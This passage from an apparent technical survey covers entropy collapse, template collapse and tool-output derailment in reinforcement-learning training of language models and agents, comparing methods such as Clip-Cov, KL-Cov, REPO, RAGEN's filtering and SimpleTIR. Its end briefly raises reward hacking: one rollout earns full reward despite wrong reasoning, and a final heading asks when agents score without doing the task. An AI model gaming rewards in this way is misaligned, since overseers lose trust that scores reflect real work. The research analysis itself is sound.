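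A pretrained model's preferred token is often right, so the first case is more common. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher for easier problems. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) later tested the approximation in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* by comparing successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases.

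### Restricting a few tokens

A small number of tokens account for much of the effect. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution to the covariance was 0.003 per token, but it was 5.65 among the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues therefore proposed two methods that restrict only such tokens. The first, *Clip-Cov*, leaves some of them out of the update:

1. For each token in a batch of answers, subtract the batch average from its log-probability and from its advantage, and multiply the two results.
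2. Find the tokens for which this product is between 1 and 5.
3. Choose some of these at random, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch.
4. Ignore the chosen tokens when updating the model.

The second, *KL-Cov*, still learns from the tokens but limits how far they move:

1. Calculate the same product for each token.
2. Select the tokens with the highest products: the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model.
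3. Add a KL penalty for moving their probabilities away from those of the policy that wrote the answers.

This penalty doesn't tie the model to the reference model, because the policy that writes the answers changes throughout training.

The table compares the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. Clip-higher is an existing technique that raises the upper limit in PPO's clipping rule from 0.2 to 0.28.

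| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 22.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 22.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% | 30.8% |

KL-Cov beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks at both sizes, and Clip-Cov did so on all but one. The ranking of the two new methods at 7B is uncertain, because averaging the seven published scores gives 41.7% for Clip-Cov and 41.1% for KL-Cov. Late in training, KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between entropy and accuracy across different settings of their methods.

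When the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero, Clip-Cov mainly blocks updates that would make rare tokens in failed answers even rarer. This differs from the common description of these methods as restraining a model's favourite tokens. Even a token with a probability of 100% has a log-probability only 0.3 above the average. Multiplying that by 2.65, the highest advantage GRPO can give in a group of eight, gives 0.8, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select the token. A token with a probability of 1% in a failed answer with an advantage of −1 has a much higher product, 4.3.

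Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this explanation. The tokens with the highest covariance accounted for 70% to 99% of the total positive covariance in failed answers, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones.

The product is also only a rough guide to how a token affects entropy. The formula compares alternatives at one position in an answer, but Clip-Cov and KL-Cov compare tokens from many positions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticises the earlier estimate for treating different states as equivalent.

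### How clipping changes entropy

The clipping rule used in PPO and GRPO also affects entropy. It stops pushing a token's probability up in successful answers once it exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, and stops pushing it down in failed answers once it drops below 1 − ε times that value.

With ε = 0.2, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 1% is 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the limit is an unreachable 108%. The upper limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy because, when a 1% token appears in a failed answer, training stops reducing its probability at 0.8%.

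*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves these two effects for simplified updates. The proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability, which is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Clipping had no such effect in a randomly initialized model, whose token probabilities were nearly even.

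Park and colleagues rewarded models at random, regardless of their answers, to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. Entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models when the upper and lower clipping limits were both 0.2, because the upper limit had the stronger effect. When they removed the upper limit in one of the Qwen models, entropy rose.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

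| Clipping | pass@32 | Accuracy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct, but made almost no difference to average accuracy per answer. When a smaller model was trained with 15 combinations of limits, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with accuracy per answer.

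Raising the upper limit can also cause problems later in training. In Cui and colleagues' runs, clip-higher improved accuracy at first, but training then became unstable. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that the technique prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. In its runs, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were common early on, but by steps 80 to 200 the answers followed rigid templates built around words such as "so" and "let". The paper attributes this to *entropy explosion*, in which too much randomness weakens the learning signal.

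### When rounding causes the collapse

Numerical rounding can also change how often tokens reach the clipping limits. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit number format, before calculating the ratio of new to old probability. Near a log-probability of −4.6, or a probability of 1%, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.031 apart. Rounding both log-probabilities can therefore change the ratio by about 3%, which is a large error when the limit is 20% away.

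The errors don't cancel out, because an error in the log-probabilities raises the ratio by more than an equal and opposite error lowers it. Tokens reach the upper limit too often and the lower limit too rarely, and both effects reduce entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with more precision. They tested this with DAPO, which includes clip-higher, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses apps to complete everyday tasks. Entropy had collapsed before the correction but rose afterwards. Some reported cases of entropy collapse may therefore have come partly from the software rather than the algorithm.

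### Entropy bonuses and adaptive targets

The traditional way to keep a policy random is to add an *entropy bonus* to the training objective, equal to a coefficient times the entropy. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. The bonus had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but the model did no better than the others. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

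Sampling answers at a higher *temperature*, which makes token probabilities more even, doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* cites earlier evidence that a higher temperature delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

A fixed coefficient can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another, so adaptive methods adjust it as entropy changes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that adjusts the bonus to keep entropy above a threshold. In one setting, the threshold was 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training.

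Petrenko and colleagues proposed two adaptive methods in March 2026. *REPO* changes each token's advantage to

A′ = A − β · ( log π(a) − average log π )

The average log-probability covers all the tokens the model could have chosen at that position. A positive β raises the advantage for rare tokens and lowers it for likely ones. In the REPO-R version, β is the absolute value of the original advantage times a number ζ. With ζ = 0.05, a token whose log-probability is 4 below the average gets an advantage of 1.2 instead of 1 in a successful answer, and −0.8 instead of −1 in a failed one.

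A simple controller sets ζ:

1. Measure the policy's entropy in the first round of training and start with a small ζ.
2. After each round, double ζ if entropy is below its initial value and halve it if entropy is above.
3. If ζ becomes very small, reverse its sign, so that the method can also push entropy down.

Computing an ordinary entropy bonus takes a lot of memory because it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, while REPO needs only the probability of the token the model chose.

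The other method, *ADAPO*, adapts the upper clipping limit. The limit starts at 0.28. After each round, it rises by 5% if entropy is below its initial value and falls by 5% if entropy is above it, staying between 0.2 and 0.32.

On AppWorld and AIME problems, REPO-R did better than GRPO, and ADAPO did better than DAPO. The benefit was clearer on AppWorld. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models they started from had already been trained extensively for AIME-style problems, leaving less to explore.

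Preserving entropy also helped models trained on one of these tasks and then the other. Models first trained with GRPO, which removed nearly 90% of their entropy, learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R learned it much better.

However, the paper's best AppWorld result came from a method with no entropy control. RLOO, with fresh answers for each update and FP16 precision, completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. The GRPO runs used each batch of answers for several updates, which tends to make entropy fall faster. For teams that can generate fresh answers for each update, avoiding reuse and rounding errors may matter more than adding an entropy controller. Fresh answers slow down large distributed systems, though, because answer generation and training have to wait for each other.

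### Low entropy with good accuracy

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six methods on the same 8,000 mathematics problems. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was still close to GRPO's, which suggests that low entropy doesn't always stop useful learning.

| Model and training | MATH-500, one answer | MATH-500, pass@64 | Strategies retained |
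|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, untrained | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

The last column compares the effective number of strategies among correct, validly reasoned answers after training with the number before. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90 to 10 split counts as 1.38. GTPO had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest strategies of the methods with reported results. Its near-zero entropy therefore accompanied a loss of variety that was barely visible in single-answer accuracy.

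In other results, higher entropy didn't go with higher accuracy. At 3B parameters, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy despite ending with one of the lowest entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy but was less accurate. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

They explain the mismatch by separating successful answers from failed ones. If a fraction p of answers succeed, then

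average entropy = p · (entropy in successful answers) + (1 − p) · (entropy in failed answers)

Suppose successful answers have an average entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.5. If the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, the overall entropy falls from 0.38 to 0.26, even if successful answers remain as varied as before.

Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 final models in this comparison. The difference remained when Yu and colleagues compared successful and failed answers to the same questions, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. Some of the fall in entropy during training can therefore come from the models making fewer mistakes.

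### A crash during entropy control

The Clip-Cov run at 7B failed suddenly. According to the text of "Not All Entropy Is Equal", accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, but the crash is enormous by either figure.)

The model's responses had grown until they reached the maximum length, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The checker gave no reward to a response without a boxed answer, however good its reasoning.

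Because nearly every answer failed, GRPO-style training had almost no signal to teach the model to finish its answers again. Clip-Cov couldn't help because it only removes some tokens from an update, and in most updates around the crash it had none to select. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself in this way, but they don't establish what first made the answers so long.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' lessons from reinforcement learning runs, recommends Clip-Cov but notes that one run that used it did well early on before response lengths collapsed. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful learning. These are observations of single runs, so they show that such patterns can occur but not how often, or whether Clip-Cov caused the collapse in response lengths.

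### Rolling back after a stall

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a rule that treats only some falls in entropy as a problem. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that can search the web and inspect images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per task. An early choice can determine which sources such an agent reads for the rest of the task, so even a small loss of randomness may rule out many later paths.

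In Long-MDR, a fall in entropy counts as collapse only if it continues for some time and the reward has also stopped rising. The researchers then do the following:

1. Return to the last saved version of the model from before the collapse.
2. Restore the optimizer's state as well, including its record of recent gradients.
3. Continue training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.
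4. Stop when the reward reaches a new plateau.

The training doesn't use a strong entropy bonus from the start because an untrained agent already explores a lot, and more randomness could stop it from repeating its first successes. The main run restarted from step 20 and changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so it's unclear which one helped. The test at step 25 also allowed 75 rounds of tool use, which makes it hard to compare with tests under a smaller limit.

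The rule can't distinguish a model that has stopped learning too early from one that has learned all it can. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, entropy and accuracy both levelled off in ordinary runs, so many of those runs would probably have triggered the rule. But if the reward rises above its old plateau after the restart, the model still had something to learn. Otherwise, the researchers have lost some computing time but can keep the earlier model.

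### A useful alarm but a poor target

Entropy takes little compute to measure and often changes early, so a sharp fall is a good reason to look more closely at a run. The fall is most worrying if reward has stopped rising while the model still fails many problems. But GTPO shows that researchers who wait for reward to stall can miss a loss of variety, because single-answer accuracy can stay high. Measuring pass@k periodically would catch some of these cases.

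A policy can also fail without its entropy falling. The collapsed game agents in Moalla and colleagues' experiments had high entropy because they chose almost at random in every state. A language model can keep varying its wording after its reasoning has stopped depending on the prompt. This failure can be detected with mutual information, a measure of dependence. In the Clip-Cov crash, answer length and the share of answers in the required format would have been more direct warnings than entropy.

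Entropy is a flawed target because very different policies can have the same entropy. One model might alternate between two methods of solving a problem, while another might always use the same method but alternate between two phrasings. A controller that measures only token entropy can't detect which kind of variety it is preserving.

Holding entropy at its starting value may force a model to become more random where it already succeeds. In the example with successful and failed answers, entropy should fall from 0.38 to 0.26 as the model improves. If the entropy of the remaining failed answers stays at 0.5, keeping the total at 0.38 requires raising the entropy of successful answers from 0.2 to 0.35. The added randomness might preserve alternative solutions, but it might only produce odd wording and occasional mistakes.

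*SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance rises with entropy up to a point and then falls. The best level also depends on how the model will be used. Park and colleagues' results suggest that extra randomness is more useful when a program can check 32 answers than when a user will read only one. If the aim is to keep several good solutions, measuring the variety of correct answers would be more direct, but that requires a reliable way to tell one solution from another.

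## How do language-model agents collapse over many turns?

On each turn, a language-model agent reads an observation, writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a game move or a web search, and reads the result. Over many turns, its reasoning can shrink to a stock phrase or stop depending on what the agent has just read. Unfamiliar text from a tool can also cause the agent to write nonsense.

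### What changes after the first turn

A model that answers once sees only a prompt written by someone else, but an agent at its fifth turn also sees everything it wrote in the first four turns and everything its tools or the game sent back. An early mistake therefore affects what it reads for the rest of the task. The training update usually excludes text from the tools or the game, so the model doesn't learn to write error messages or search results, but it still has to respond to them.

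Agents often receive a reward only at the end of a task. If an agent gets each turn right 90% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes 59% of 5-turn tasks, 12% of 20-turn tasks and 0.5% of 50-turn tasks. With groups of eight rollouts, 65% of groups contain a success at 20 turns but only 4% do at 50, so GRPO gets no learning signal from most groups at that length. When one rollout does succeed, GRPO assigns its positive advantage to every turn, including those that contributed nothing.

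### The Echo Trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks:

- *Bandit*: The agent chooses once between two options with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. One always pays 0.15, while the other pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing.
- *Sokoban*: The agent pushes a box onto a target in a small grid. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
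- *Frozen Lake*: The agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, and only a third of moves go in the intended direction.
- *WebShop*: The agent searches a simulated online shop and buys a product that matches a request.

The main experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three tasks and one with 3 billion for WebShop. Each training round used 8 starting situations with 16 rollouts each, and each rollout lasted at most five turns and ten actions.

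In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed, though it collapsed later with PPO than with GRPO. GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, possibly because PPO has to estimate future returns and the slippery ice makes them hard to predict. Both methods did well in WebShop, where the model's initial performance was much higher.

Before training, the Bandit model discussed what the two arms' names might suggest, such as strength for a dragon and creativity for a phoenix. After 150 training steps, it wrote close variants of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. *RAGEN* calls this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces phrases that happened to earn reward, so the model produces them more often, and its next round of training data contains more of them.

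Bandit has only one turn, so these examples don't show that the trap depends on many turns. Dragon also gives a higher average reward. Once the model has learned this, it gains nothing by discussing the names, and a fixed phrase is harmless as long as the model still makes the right choice.

Several measurements changed before or during the collapses. In the table, the spread of rewards is the standard deviation of rewards among rollouts from the same starting situation.

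| Task | Spread of rewards (PPO) | Mean reward (PPO) | Sudden jumps in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Falls near step 10 | Falls near step 10 | Step 110 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |

In Frozen Lake, the spread gave 50 steps of warning while performance was still near its best, but in Sokoban it gave none. The agents rarely recovered once the gradients jumped.

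A low spread is ambiguous on its own. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the agent succeeds with probability p, the spread is √(p·(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at both 10% and 90% success. In Bandit, the spread is zero for an agent that always takes the safe option and 0.43 for one that always takes the better, risky option. The low point at step 70 may therefore reflect a temporary preference for the safe option rather than the start of collapse.

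The researchers tried updating the model only on the starting situations whose outcomes varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the whole run. The filtering helped GRPO less. Their full method, StarPO-S, keeps only the top 25%, drops the KL penalty, and raises PPO's upper clipping limit. It made less difference in WebShop, where outcomes already varied a lot.

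Reasoning also became shorter, falling from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps in Sokoban. An agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it. When the grid was drawn with different symbols, the agent without reasoning did better, at 26.2% against 18.8%. The reward depended almost entirely on the outcome, so good reasoning earned no more than a lucky guess. In one rollout, the agent misdescribed where the box and target were but still pushed the box onto the target and earned the full reward.

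### Varied wording that ignores the input

An Echo Trap is fairly easy to notice because the model repeats itself. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up from April 2026, describe a less visible failure. In *template collapse*, the model's reasoning still varies in wording but no longer depends on the input. The paper separates the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

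H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is how much the reasoning varies across all inputs, and H(Z | X) is how much it still varies when the input stays the same. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Researchers who monitor entropy normally measure something close to H(Z | X).

For example, suppose an agent alternates between two Sokoban puzzles, one where it should push the box right and one where it should push it down. In both puzzles, an agent in template collapse might choose with equal probability among "I will plan my moves", "I need to get the box to the target", "I should be careful here" and "I will push the box into place". A better agent has two ways of saying "push right" for the first puzzle and two ways of saying "push down" for the second.

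| Regime | Reasoning in the example | Variety within one puzzle, H(Z given X) | Dependence on the puzzle, I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Two suitable sentences for each puzzle | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Template collapse | The same four sentences for both | 1.39 | 0 |
| Compressed reasoning | One suitable sentence for each puzzle | 0 | 0.69 |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same single sentence for both | 0 | 0 |

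The first two agents have the same total variety, 1.39 nats. Anyone who measured only the variety within each puzzle would rate the collapsed agent twice as high as the better one.

### Matching reasoning to its prompt

The exact mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it by testing whether the reasoning reveals which prompt it came from:

1. Take a batch of prompts and several pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for each.
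2. Calculate how likely the model would be to write each piece after every prompt in the batch.
3. Count a match if the piece is most likely after its own prompt.

If the reasoning ignores the input, matches occur only by chance, which means 1 in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts. (The main experiments used 8 prompts per batch, so chance was 1 in 8.)

A second version divides the probability of the reasoning given its own prompt by its average probability over all the prompts, then takes the log. In the Sokoban example, the better agent's sentences have a probability of 50% given their own puzzle and 25% on average, so the result is log(0.5/0.25), or 0.69. For the collapsed agent, both probabilities are 25%, so the result is zero.

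In training runs without countermeasures, the share of matches fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the format of answers could not replace measuring matches, because some runs kept almost perfect formatting while their reasoning depended little on the input.

The researchers also compared runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and filter settings. The best version of the mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimate and task success ranked the runs identically. The estimate tracks task success more closely than entropy does, but it leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained.

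Some runs went against the trend. In a set of Sokoban experiments, the most successful run solved 45% of validation puzzles with a matching rate of only 36%. Another run had a matching rate of 91% but solved 16% at best and later collapsed. A model can mention details of the current puzzle and still plan a bad move, so the test measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, not how good the reasoning is.

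### Can KL and entropy terms cause the collapse?

KL penalties and entropy bonuses usually serve to preserve variety. *RAGEN-2* argues that they can also wash out the differences between a model's responses to different inputs. Its explanation compares a signal from the reward with noise from other parts of the update. For a prompt x, the size of the gradient from the reward has an upper limit:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ C · √Var(R | x)

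Var(R | x) is the variance of the reward among rollouts from that prompt, and C depends on how strongly the network's weights affect the probabilities of those rollouts. If half of the rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the square root of the variance is 0.5. If only 2% succeed, it is 0.14, and if all succeed or all fail, it is zero. The gradient from the KL and entropy terms doesn't shrink with the reward variance, so those terms account for most of the update on prompts with nearly uniform rewards.

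The Sokoban example shows how an entropy bonus could do harm. If both agents earn the same reward, the bonus favours the agent in template collapse, whose entropy within each puzzle is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for the other agent. With the paper's coefficient of 0.001, that advantage is only 0.0007. It matters only when the model earns no extra reward for adapting its reasoning to the puzzle.

The case against the KL penalty is weaker. The penalty compares the new model with the reference model on the same prompt, so if the reference model's reasoning depends on the input, staying close to it should preserve that dependence. The paper's own appendix makes this argument. StarPO-S improved without the KL penalty, but removing it also gave the model more freedom to learn, which could explain the improvement.

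The measurements don't settle the matter. The researchers divided Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Estimated dependence on the input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

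This is good evidence that training on prompts with varied rewards helps. But it doesn't show that KL and entropy terms caused the loss of dependence on the input, because prompts with uniform rewards provide little training signal under any theory. In another comparison, runs with KL or entropy regularisation kept a stable dependence on the input, while the untreated run lost it. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these terms cause the loss, unless their strength matters a lot. Very strong entropy bonuses did make training unstable.

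The theory also fits GRPO less well, because the upper limit assumes that an advantage is the reward minus the average, while GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. A group whose rewards differ only slightly therefore still gets full-sized advantages. If those differences are due to luck, the update is strong but mostly noise.

### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* is a more flexible version of the earlier filter. In each round of training, it works as follows:

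1. Sample several rollouts from each prompt and calculate the variance of their rewards.
2. Rank the prompts from highest to lowest variance.
3. Keep prompts from the top of the list until they account for 90% of the total variance.
4. Update the model only on those prompts.

Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The first three account for 15 of the total 16, which is more than 90%, so the method keeps them and drops the other five. A filter that always kept half the prompts would also have kept the fourth, which has almost no signal.

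The next table shows success rates without and with the filter. In MetaMathQA, the agent answers mathematics questions with several attempts allowed, and in Countdown it must write a sum that reaches a target number. Frozen Lake was much less slippery than in the first study, with 98% of moves going as intended.

| Model and method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
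| 0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 17.0% → 23.2% | 36.5% → 38.1% | 80.3% → 87.3% | 56.6% → 58.2% |
| 3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| 3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| 3B, DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |

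The filter improved scores most consistently on Sokoban, while many of the other changes were small. It had very little effect with Dr. GRPO, where the Sokoban score fell by 0.4 points. The largest gain came from a 3-billion-parameter model given Frozen Lake as images, whose success rate rose from 19.5% to 79.0%. These are the best scores during each run, so they don't show whether an agent collapsed afterwards.

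The size of the benefit is uncertain even in Sokoban. Across several of the paper's experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model, which appear to use the same basic settings, success ranged from 12.9% to about 17% without the filter and from 23.6% to 38% with it. More varied training puzzles may also provide some of the same benefit. In one comparison, the model reached 23.6% with 128 puzzles, one attempt each and no filter, the same as with 8 puzzles, 16 attempts each and the filter, although filtering did shorten each training step by about a quarter.

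Reward variance is useful only if it reflects what the agent did. When the researchers made Frozen Lake more random, the filter kept its advantage with up to half of the moves random but lost it at 80% to 100%, when much of the variance came from luck. Filtering can also do harm when all prompts have similar variance, because it then discards data almost arbitrarily. In one Frozen Lake run with GRPO, it lowered success by 5 points. The paper suggests checking the ratio of the standard deviation of the prompts' variances to their mean before using the filter. This ratio was 0.33 in the run that got worse and above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings that improved.

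### When tool output derails the model

Agents that use tools can break down in another way. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing. Its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models started without examples of how to use the tool.

Training was stable when the model could write only one response, but when it took several turns, performance collapsed and the gradients repeatedly became enormous. The researchers traced the problem to tool output that looked very different from the text the model had learned from. After reading it, the model chose unlikely words more often, and those words became part of what it read on the next turn. In one rollout, the first turn was normal, the second and third contained improbable passages, and the fourth was nonsense.

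Unlikely tokens cause large gradients for two reasons. One appears in the formula for the gradient with respect to the network's output scores, which includes the factor

√( 1 − 2·P(c) + Σ P(j)² )

P(c) is the probability of the token the model sampled, and the sum runs over every token it could have sampled. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. The factor is 0.014 if it samples the likely token and 1.40 if it samples the unlikely one, about a hundred times as large.

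The other reason is that the clipping rule sets no upper limit on the probability ratio for tokens in a failed rollout. If updates on other tokens raise a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, its ratio is 10 and its gradient becomes ten times as large.

If an agent reasons correctly for three turns and writes nonsense on the fourth, the whole rollout fails and training makes all four turns less likely. The agent can reduce this risk by answering in one turn, and Xue and colleagues report that policies tend to collapse towards single-turn answers.

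SimpleTIR excludes from the update any rollout that contains a *void turn*, which is a response with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for example because the model stopped halfway through a line. Void turns are rare in successful rollouts. Excluding rollouts that contain them removes the large gradients and keeps good early turns from being penalised. Filtering out rollouts with very unlikely tokens or very high ratios did not stabilise training.

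SimpleTIR's 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% on the 2024 AIME. The paper's main comparison is with a model that scored 22.1% but couldn't use code, so the difference includes the benefit of the tool. ZeroTIR, an earlier method that also trained an untuned base model to use code, scored 39.6%. At 32 billion parameters, SimpleTIR scored 59.9% and ZeroTIR 48%. These systems differ in more than the filter, but in the paper's own set-up, ordinary multi-turn training did worse than training without tools, and adding the filter made it do better.

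An alternative is to start with supervised examples of tool use. ReTool did this with a 32-billion-parameter model already trained for mathematics, and scored 67.0%. Xue and colleagues trained without such examples, arguing that they can discourage a model from finding its own strategies.

### Does reasoning first narrow the actions?

Most agents reason before they act, but Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* that reasoning first can hold back learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. When they removed the reasoning from GRPO training, success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 83.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 86.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, the smaller model got slightly worse. Removing reasoning also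 hurt models trained only on examples, so reasoning can help with these tasks.

To explain this, Zhang and Zhang measured the entropy of the words that state the action, leaving out the reasoning. It was generally lower after the model had reasoned. They call this effect *exploration contraction*, since an agent that tries fewer actions is less likely to discover a better one.

The measurement doesn't quite establish this. Suppose an agent without reasoning looks in the fridge 40% of the time and in the cabinet and drawer 30% each, an entropy of 1.09. With reasoning, it first writes where it will look and then goes there 98% of the time, which lowers the entropy of the action to 0.11. If its reasoning picks the three places in the original proportions, the agent still visits each about as often as before, because it now makes the choice while reasoning. Zhang and Zhang reply that different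 lines of reasoning often lead to the same action. Counting the actions over many samples from the same situation would test this directly.

Their remedy, *Act-before-Reasoning* (ActRe), has two stages:

1. The agent states its action first and then writes a justification. Training also samples the key words of the action at a higher temperature.
2. The agent returns to reasoning before acting, and training continues in that order.

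The table compares success rates. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which ordinary GRPO scored slightly differently.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 78% | 57% | 65% |
| GRPO, higher temperature | 75% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 78% | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| ActRe | 83% | 86% | 64% | 69% |
| GRPO without reasoning | 84% | 87% | 63% | 73% |

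ActRe did better than raising the temperature everywhere or adding an entropy bonus, which can make the reasoning more varied without changing the actions. On ALFWorld, omitting the first stage brought the smaller model back to 73%, while keeping that stage at the normal temperature gave 81%, so most of the gain came from the order of the stages. But removing the reasoning worked about as well as ActRe, so the two-stage method makes most sense for designers who want the agent to keep explaining its decisions before it acts.

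### Do these results apply to larger agents?

Much of this evidence comes from small models in short games. The Sokoban agents were limited to ten actions, far fewer than an agent needs to repair a large program. The agents in *RAGEN* also never became good at the puzzle. In one comparison, agents trained with StarPO-S solved 20.3% of puzzles, while those trained on solved examples solved 74.6%. Some of the collapses may therefore have happened because a struggling agent can learn little from its own attempts.

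Studies of larger models cover only parts of the problem. Variance filtering raised Sokoban success by 4.6 points in a 14-billion-parameter model, close to the gain at 7 billion. SimpleTIR's results at 32 billion parameters suggest that filtering out void turns still helps on harder problems. Entropy also collapsed in the 9-billion-parameter research agent in *Long-MDR*. None of these results shows whether the reasoning of a much larger agent stops depending on its input.

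Harder tasks may make collapse less likely by encouraging more reasoning about the current situation. In a version of Bandit where the names suggested the wrong choice, reasoning shrank to 31 tokens, compared with 18 in the ordinary version. But longer tasks produce more groups in which every rollout fails, and a very capable agent produces more groups in which every rollout succeeds. In both cases, the reward doesn't distinguish between rollouts, which could make collapse more likely.

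Developers could apply the matching test to larger agents, but they would need to adapt it for long tasks. By turn 50, the context includes the agent's reasoning from 49 earlier turns, so an agent that kept repeating its own phrases would match its context easily, even if it ignored every new observation. Developers could test whether the agent was still responding to new observations by swapping only the latest one between rollouts and leaving the rest of the context unchanged.

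## When do language-model agents score without doing the task?

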